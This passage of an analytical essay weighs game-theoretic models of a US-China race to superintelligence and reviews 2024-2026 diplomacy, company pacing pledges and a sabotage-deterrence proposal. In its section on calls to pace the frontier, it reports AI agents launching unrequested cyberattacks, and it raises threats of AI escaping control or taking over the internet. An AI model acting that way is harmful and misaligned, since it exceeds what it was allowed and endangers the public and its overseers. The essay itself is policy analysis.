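Their doubts have some historical support, since the American atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. A country that lost an AI race might also still have nuclear missiles on submarines, and the winner would have to find and destroy nearly all of them before it could safely dictate terms. But superintelligence might be good at finding and destroying them, or at defeating a rival without a war. A few months' lead could be decisive if AI research sped up enough in that time, but rivals who could copy the results might leave even a lead of several years with little value.

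*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. It argues that a race would then defeat its own purpose, because it would make war between great powers more likely, increase the risk of losing control of the technology and undermine liberal democracy. A country that expects a rival to gain permanent domination has a strong reason to attack before that happens, so the race becomes more dangerous as the expected advantage grows.

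The earlier example shows how much this link matters. With a prize of 10 and a 10 percent risk, the threshold against a restrained rival was 90. If only the prize doubles, the threshold rises to 180. If the risk doubles too, the threshold is 80, so the bigger prize gives no extra reason to race.

These arguments are difficult for advocates of racing because a limited prize may not be worth the danger, and rivals may go to war to prevent a total one. A government might still race if it hoped to win before its rival noticed, or believed that its rival would not dare to attack. Katzke and Futerman themselves call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, in which a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too.

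The forum essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual argument for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing may be justified if a rival is certain to race, but they argue that this certainty is implausible and that a country's own behavior affects what its rival does. Tan's model takes the rival's acceleration as given, so the disagreement is less about mathematics than about whether countries can still influence the race.

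### Which assumptions evidence could settle

The four main models give different answers largely because they make different assumptions about added danger, observation and the loser's position:

| Model | Does racing add danger if the rival races? | Can each side see and respond? | What the loser keeps | Effect of a greater danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Only in the version with many rounds | A smaller payoff | Restraint becomes possible |
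| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, slightly | No | Nothing if *W* = 1 | Restraint becomes possible, then automatic |
| Tan | No | No | Almost nothing | A larger loss has no effect |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Only for the developer ahead | Yes, sometimes after a delay | Reduced profits | Pacing becomes possible, then permanent racing ends |

Observation is the easiest of these to test. Governments could run exercises in which one team hides a large AI project and another tries to find it. Evaluators with access to companies could measure how far internal systems are ahead of released ones. These tests would give negotiators an idea of how long a cheater could stay hidden, although a real government might hide a project better than the exercise team did.

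Evidence can also show whether a second project adds much danger. If two projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined risk is 19 percent. In the earlier example, a country would then hold back while its rival raced if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded 82. If both projects would fail for the same reason, the second adds no risk, and the country would race however large the catastrophe. Researchers could give systems from different developers the same tests and see whether they fail in the same ways. Shared failures would support the assumption that Tan and Abraham and colleagues make.

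Another open question is whether safety research can continue during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh assume that it advances at a fixed speed whatever the developers do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the opposing argument, that researchers need more powerful systems both to study and to help with the work. If that is entirely right, the safe level stops rising when development stops, and a developer that has gone beyond it could wait forever for it to catch up. Researchers can partly test this by checking whether safety methods developed on older systems still work on newer ones.

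The size of the winner's prize is harder to establish in advance. Analysts can measure how quickly followers catch up with leaders today, and whether the gap grows as AI does more of the research. A growing gap would be evidence for a lasting prize, but it would not show whether a leader could turn better AI into control over a nuclear-armed state.

The chance of losing control of superintelligence may be the hardest quantity to measure. Surveys record only what experts believe, and failures in weaker systems may not resemble those in stronger ones. The United States could learn what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city by testing one on a remote atoll, but there may be no safe place to test whether a superintelligence would escape.

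A government also cannot learn from evidence how bad defeat would be compared with ruin. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman assumed that the most hostile rivals would consider defeat as bad as ruin. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that means a *C* of 0, and two equal countries with this value would both race at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

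## Whether the shift is happening between Washington and Beijing

Outsiders cannot measure how bad a government's leaders think defeat would be compared with catastrophe. They can only look at what the leaders say and do, and ask whether a government that feared only losing would have done the same. Such a government would gladly warn of a shared danger if the warning might slow its rival, and it would accept a hotline that helped both sides. It would be much less willing to give up a lead, open its laboratories or leave a powerful system unbuilt. Gorbachev became credible by making concessions of this kind.

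Statements still matter because they can commit officials at home. But Malenkov retracted his warning about the end of civilization within weeks, whereas destroying a missile in front of inspectors is irreversible.

### What the two governments have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Lonergan (2026) recalls in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* A government intent on winning the rivalry would have agreed to this as readily as one that feared catastrophe, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. The agreement did not require either side to dismantle anything or let the other verify its compliance.

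Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed despite limited trust. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported.

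Shortly before Xi came to Washington in late September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. At the summit, the presidents agreed to set up a communication channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese texts together, and they match almost word for word. The main difference is that the Chinese text still calls the technology AI, although the White House announced that both countries had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

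The incident channel looks like the hotline of 1963, but its failure would be harder to detect. Washington and Moscow would both have known at once if the hotline stopped working. If the AI channel is silent, neither Washington nor Beijing can tell whether the other has had no accident or has hidden one. Reporting an accident also means telling a rival that one of your systems got out of control. Setting up the channel therefore risked little, and the first honest use of it would be much better evidence of shared fear.

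Lonergan points out that the September arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow AI development in either country. She classes them as confidence-building measures (voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and misunderstanding) rather than arms control. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts told CBS that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

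The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump sounded more cooperative, telling reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence*. If only Trump has described an agreement, China has not committed itself to much.

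Bessent was more specific. He said the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He did not define "major" or describe how either country could check what the other's weapons do. He also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why the two presidents were able to reach it.

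The understandings of 2024 and 2026 limit what AI may decide to do with weapons, but not the building of more powerful AI. Fear of nuclear war restrained the superpowers far more in using their weapons than in building them, and Washington and Beijing have likewise started by limiting use. But an AI system could escape control before anyone used it as a weapon, so that danger could remain even if both governments fully kept an agreement about weapons.

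### The *Qiushi* essay

On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI might improve itself faster and faster in an "intelligence explosion", then develop goals at odds with what humans expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

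In 1954 Malenkov contradicted his party's doctrine in a speech, and his rivals used it against him. The *Qiushi* warning appeared in the journal where the Chinese Communist Party explains its doctrine, so an official who repeats it now takes much less risk. Some readers may still take the warning as the journal's own opinion, as jacquesthibs cautions. It also did not call for China or anyone else to slow down.

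One reason to discount warnings from Beijing is that a country behind in a race gains from a pause, so it might talk about danger whatever it believed. In 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bombs, proposed that everyone ban them before discussing inspections. Xi's repeated calls to keep AI "under human control" could be a similar tactic. The essay is harder to explain that way because it doesn't ask the Americans to slow down, as a journal with that aim presumably would have. It is better evidence of what some senior people in the party believe than of what they intend to do.

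Another sign came in September, when China released version 3.0 of its AI safety governance framework, which lists loss of control among the risks. Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect, notes this in an interview with Zhang (2026), *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*. But the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun to expect AI as capable as people, but not AI far beyond them. A leader who shares that expectation has much to gain from the race and less reason to think it could end in catastrophe.

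### The calls to pace the frontier

In the United States the alarm came mainly from the companies. On September 9 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, gives a figure of about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026).

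If the rival is holding back, a 10 percent risk of catastrophe justifies restraint only when the catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. At Irving's 50 percent, the catastrophe only has to be worse than winning is good.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of AI agents, in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet in six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

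1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised similar access, and that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call. OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI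 workers also petitioned the American government for regulation.

The Soviet bomb designers who drafted a warning in 1954 could only give it to a minister and hope he would act, whereas Amodei and Altman run the projects they are worried about and can slow them down themselves. Letting in evaluators and delaying a model were real sacrifices, and neither government can point to any of its own. But the plan is modest. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting" and could win a year or two for safety research without sacrificing the American lead.

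As a route to mutual restraint, Amodei's plan is weakest on China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, asks the United States to seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls", and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". China would have to accept limits while the United States kept it short of the best chips. In 1964 the Soviets rejected a missile freeze that would have left them far behind, and accepted one in 1972, when they had caught up. Chinese leaders could likewise reject this offer even if they fear a loss of control as much as Amodei does.

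### The White House accord

Trump responded to the alarm by bringing the companies together. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, and mentions the possibility of later laws. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

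If the outside evaluators get real access, they could eventually help with diplomacy, because the United States cannot show China that its companies are keeping to a limit unless someone independent can inspect them. For now, the accord sets no limit on how fast the companies may develop AI. It is also weak evidence that the White House has come to fear a shared catastrophe, since a government that cared only about beating China would also want its companies' systems to be reliable.

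### The race that went on

On November 16, the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Bessent said afterward that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. That China would pass up better chips to depend less on the United States suggests it takes the fear of losing seriously.

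China's latest five-year plan, which Lonergan quotes, calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Trump made a similar point in September when he said, "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

AI companies are also still seeking money to compete. In a draft prospectus leaked in September, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI postponed its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

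Supporters of chip controls can argue that a large lead makes restraint safer for Washington. That is true in some of the formal models, provided the leader uses its lead to wait. But the controls can also make restraint more frightening for Beijing, because losing would leave China further behind. In the example used earlier, a country whose rival is racing holds back only if the catastrophe is worse than 362. If the controls increase the harm to China of losing from 10 to 12, that threshold rises to 452.

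### The sceptics and the replies to them

Many Americans expect China to take advantage of any slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this case and sides with Trump's view that winning is what matters. The worry is reasonable, given the accusations of theft and because there is no way to verify a limit on AI development. Smith, who takes the danger seriously, also thinks the discussion leaves out China, and wants someone to make Beijing "properly scared". One side's fear of catastrophe does not make restraint safe if the other side does not share that fear.

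The accusation of theft also gives a reason to think a slowdown would reduce the American lead less than Leavy fears. If Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models, they will have less to copy when the Americans slow down. But China may now be able to advance on its own, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they depend on copying.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone assumes that an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those would stay under American control. The second question is harder for advocates of racing, because the more decisive they expect AI to be, the more their case depends on being able to control it.

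Other critics think talk of catastrophe serves the companies that already lead. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. Some of the company's requests do fit its interests. Its policy chief asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's foreign competitors. He also asked it to require tests, which a rich company can afford more easily than a new one.

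A warning can be true even if the people giving it benefit from it, and the same test works on companies as on governments. Coxon gave up his job, Hubinger embarrassed his employer, and Anthropic accepted evaluators who may publicize its mistakes. These acts are hard to explain as marketing. The warning in the prospectus is much weaker evidence, since companies routinely list every risk they can think of before selling shares.

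Other sceptics think the danger is overstated. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and the analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is. These sceptics can point out that the estimates of 10 and 50 percent are personal judgments, and that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and, as Amodei admits, did minimal economic damage. Amodei answers that the incident shows how the agents behave, and that the next agents will be more capable. Events will test at least part of this, because if he is right about the six to twelve months, agents capable of taking over the internet could exist between March and September 2027.

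The optimists mostly argue that small agreements can grow. Miailhe wants the two countries to start by monitoring AI accidents and telling each other about them, then agree on common limits for loss of control and criminal misuse, and later bring in other countries. He thinks this is practical because the United States and China already depend on each other enough, with American chips important in China and Chinese models popular around the world. After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) also called the long-term prospects for cooperation "promising". The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is more guarded, but it also warns against ruling the two leaders out.

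Optimists can cite the hotline and the test ban of 1963 as a precedent, since the hotline demanded little of either side and the test ban followed within weeks. But the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened the leaders who agreed to both, and the hotline probably did little to bring about the test ban. Chip dependence supports Miailhe's argument but also weakens it, because Washington uses that dependence against Beijing, and Beijing is trying to end it.

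### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

Mutual assured destruction did not require Washington and Moscow to trust each other, and some strategists want an equivalent for AI. But a country on the verge of superintelligence may have no reason to fear that its rival could ruin it in return. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose using sabotage to make such a country vulnerable.

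*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would rather disable a rival's AI project than wait to see whether it led to the rival's dominance or to a loss of control over the AI. The state could use anything from covert interference to open attack. If each state expects this, neither gains by racing to build superintelligence, because the other would probably disable its project before it was finished. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

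The argument holds even if nobody fears a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a country with a restrained rival keeps racing until the catastrophe is worse than 90. Suppose the rival's sabotage would stop the country's project 60 percent of the time, and the country would lose 5 when it did. Racing would then stop being worthwhile once the catastrophe was worse than 15. If the rival notices only half of such projects, that threshold rises to 69, so the scheme depends heavily on good intelligence.

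The main objection is that a state relying on sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, since afterward it may be unable to. A state with missiles on submarines can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. The pressure to act early recreates the problem of Schelling's gunfighters, since a country that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its project and hurry, and a country that suspects a hidden project has a reason to strike on thin evidence.

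It is also unclear what would justify an attack. No training run is the obvious last step before superintelligence, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players did badly when they did not know where the danger began. Supporters can reply that the threats Schelling described worked through uncertainty, and that a government may be more careful if it does not know exactly what its rival will tolerate. But a government that does not know the limit can also cross it by mistake.

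The effects of sabotage don't necessarily last. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and many historians think Iraq then pursued the bomb more seriously and in greater secrecy. An attack might delay an AI project without destroying the knowledge behind it, and open attacks between the United States and China could lead to nuclear war. Deterrence under the proposal would then depend mostly on the nuclear weapons that both countries already have.

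Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make their expectations clear and keep data centers away from cities, so that a crisis would be less likely to escalate. Each country would have to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to leave most of their cities undefended against missiles, but by then each had a retaliatory force it could rely on. Neither the United States nor China has an equivalent in AI, so a country that left its projects exposed would have to trust its rival much more.

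### How far each side has moved

Here are the main steps toward restraint, starting with the ones that cost least in the rivalry:

| Step | What it cost |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions, 2024 | Nothing that either side is known to have wanted |
| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Nothing abroad, and some freedom to deny the danger at home |
| Human involvement in major military action, November 2026 | Unclear, because neither side can check |
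| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Little, until someone reports an accident |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Some of the companies' independence, if the outside evaluators are strict |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Some of one company's secrecy |
| OpenAI's slower work on Astra | Some of one company's time |

Beijing has spoken more strongly than Washington about the dangers of AI. An official Chinese journal has described AI as a possible threat to human survival, and Xi repeatedly brings up human control, while Trump has moved only from dismissing such fears to talking about guardrails. Americans have done more to act on these fears, but they are company leaders rather than government officials. Neither government has yet made a concession that the other would notice, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

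Beliefs in Washington and Beijing look most like those of the mid-1950s. Scientists close to the technology were frightened then, and leaders on both sides had begun to describe a disaster with no winner, but each side doubted the other's sincerity and kept building. The incident channel resembles a later stage, 1963, but there has been no equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to make the two presidents use it carefully. Even the 1950s comparison is somewhat generous. Eisenhower and Zhukov could talk about what hundreds of hydrogen bombs would do because both countries had tested such bombs. Trump and Xi have no such test to discuss, and there is no good evidence that either privately believes what the *Qiushi* essay described.
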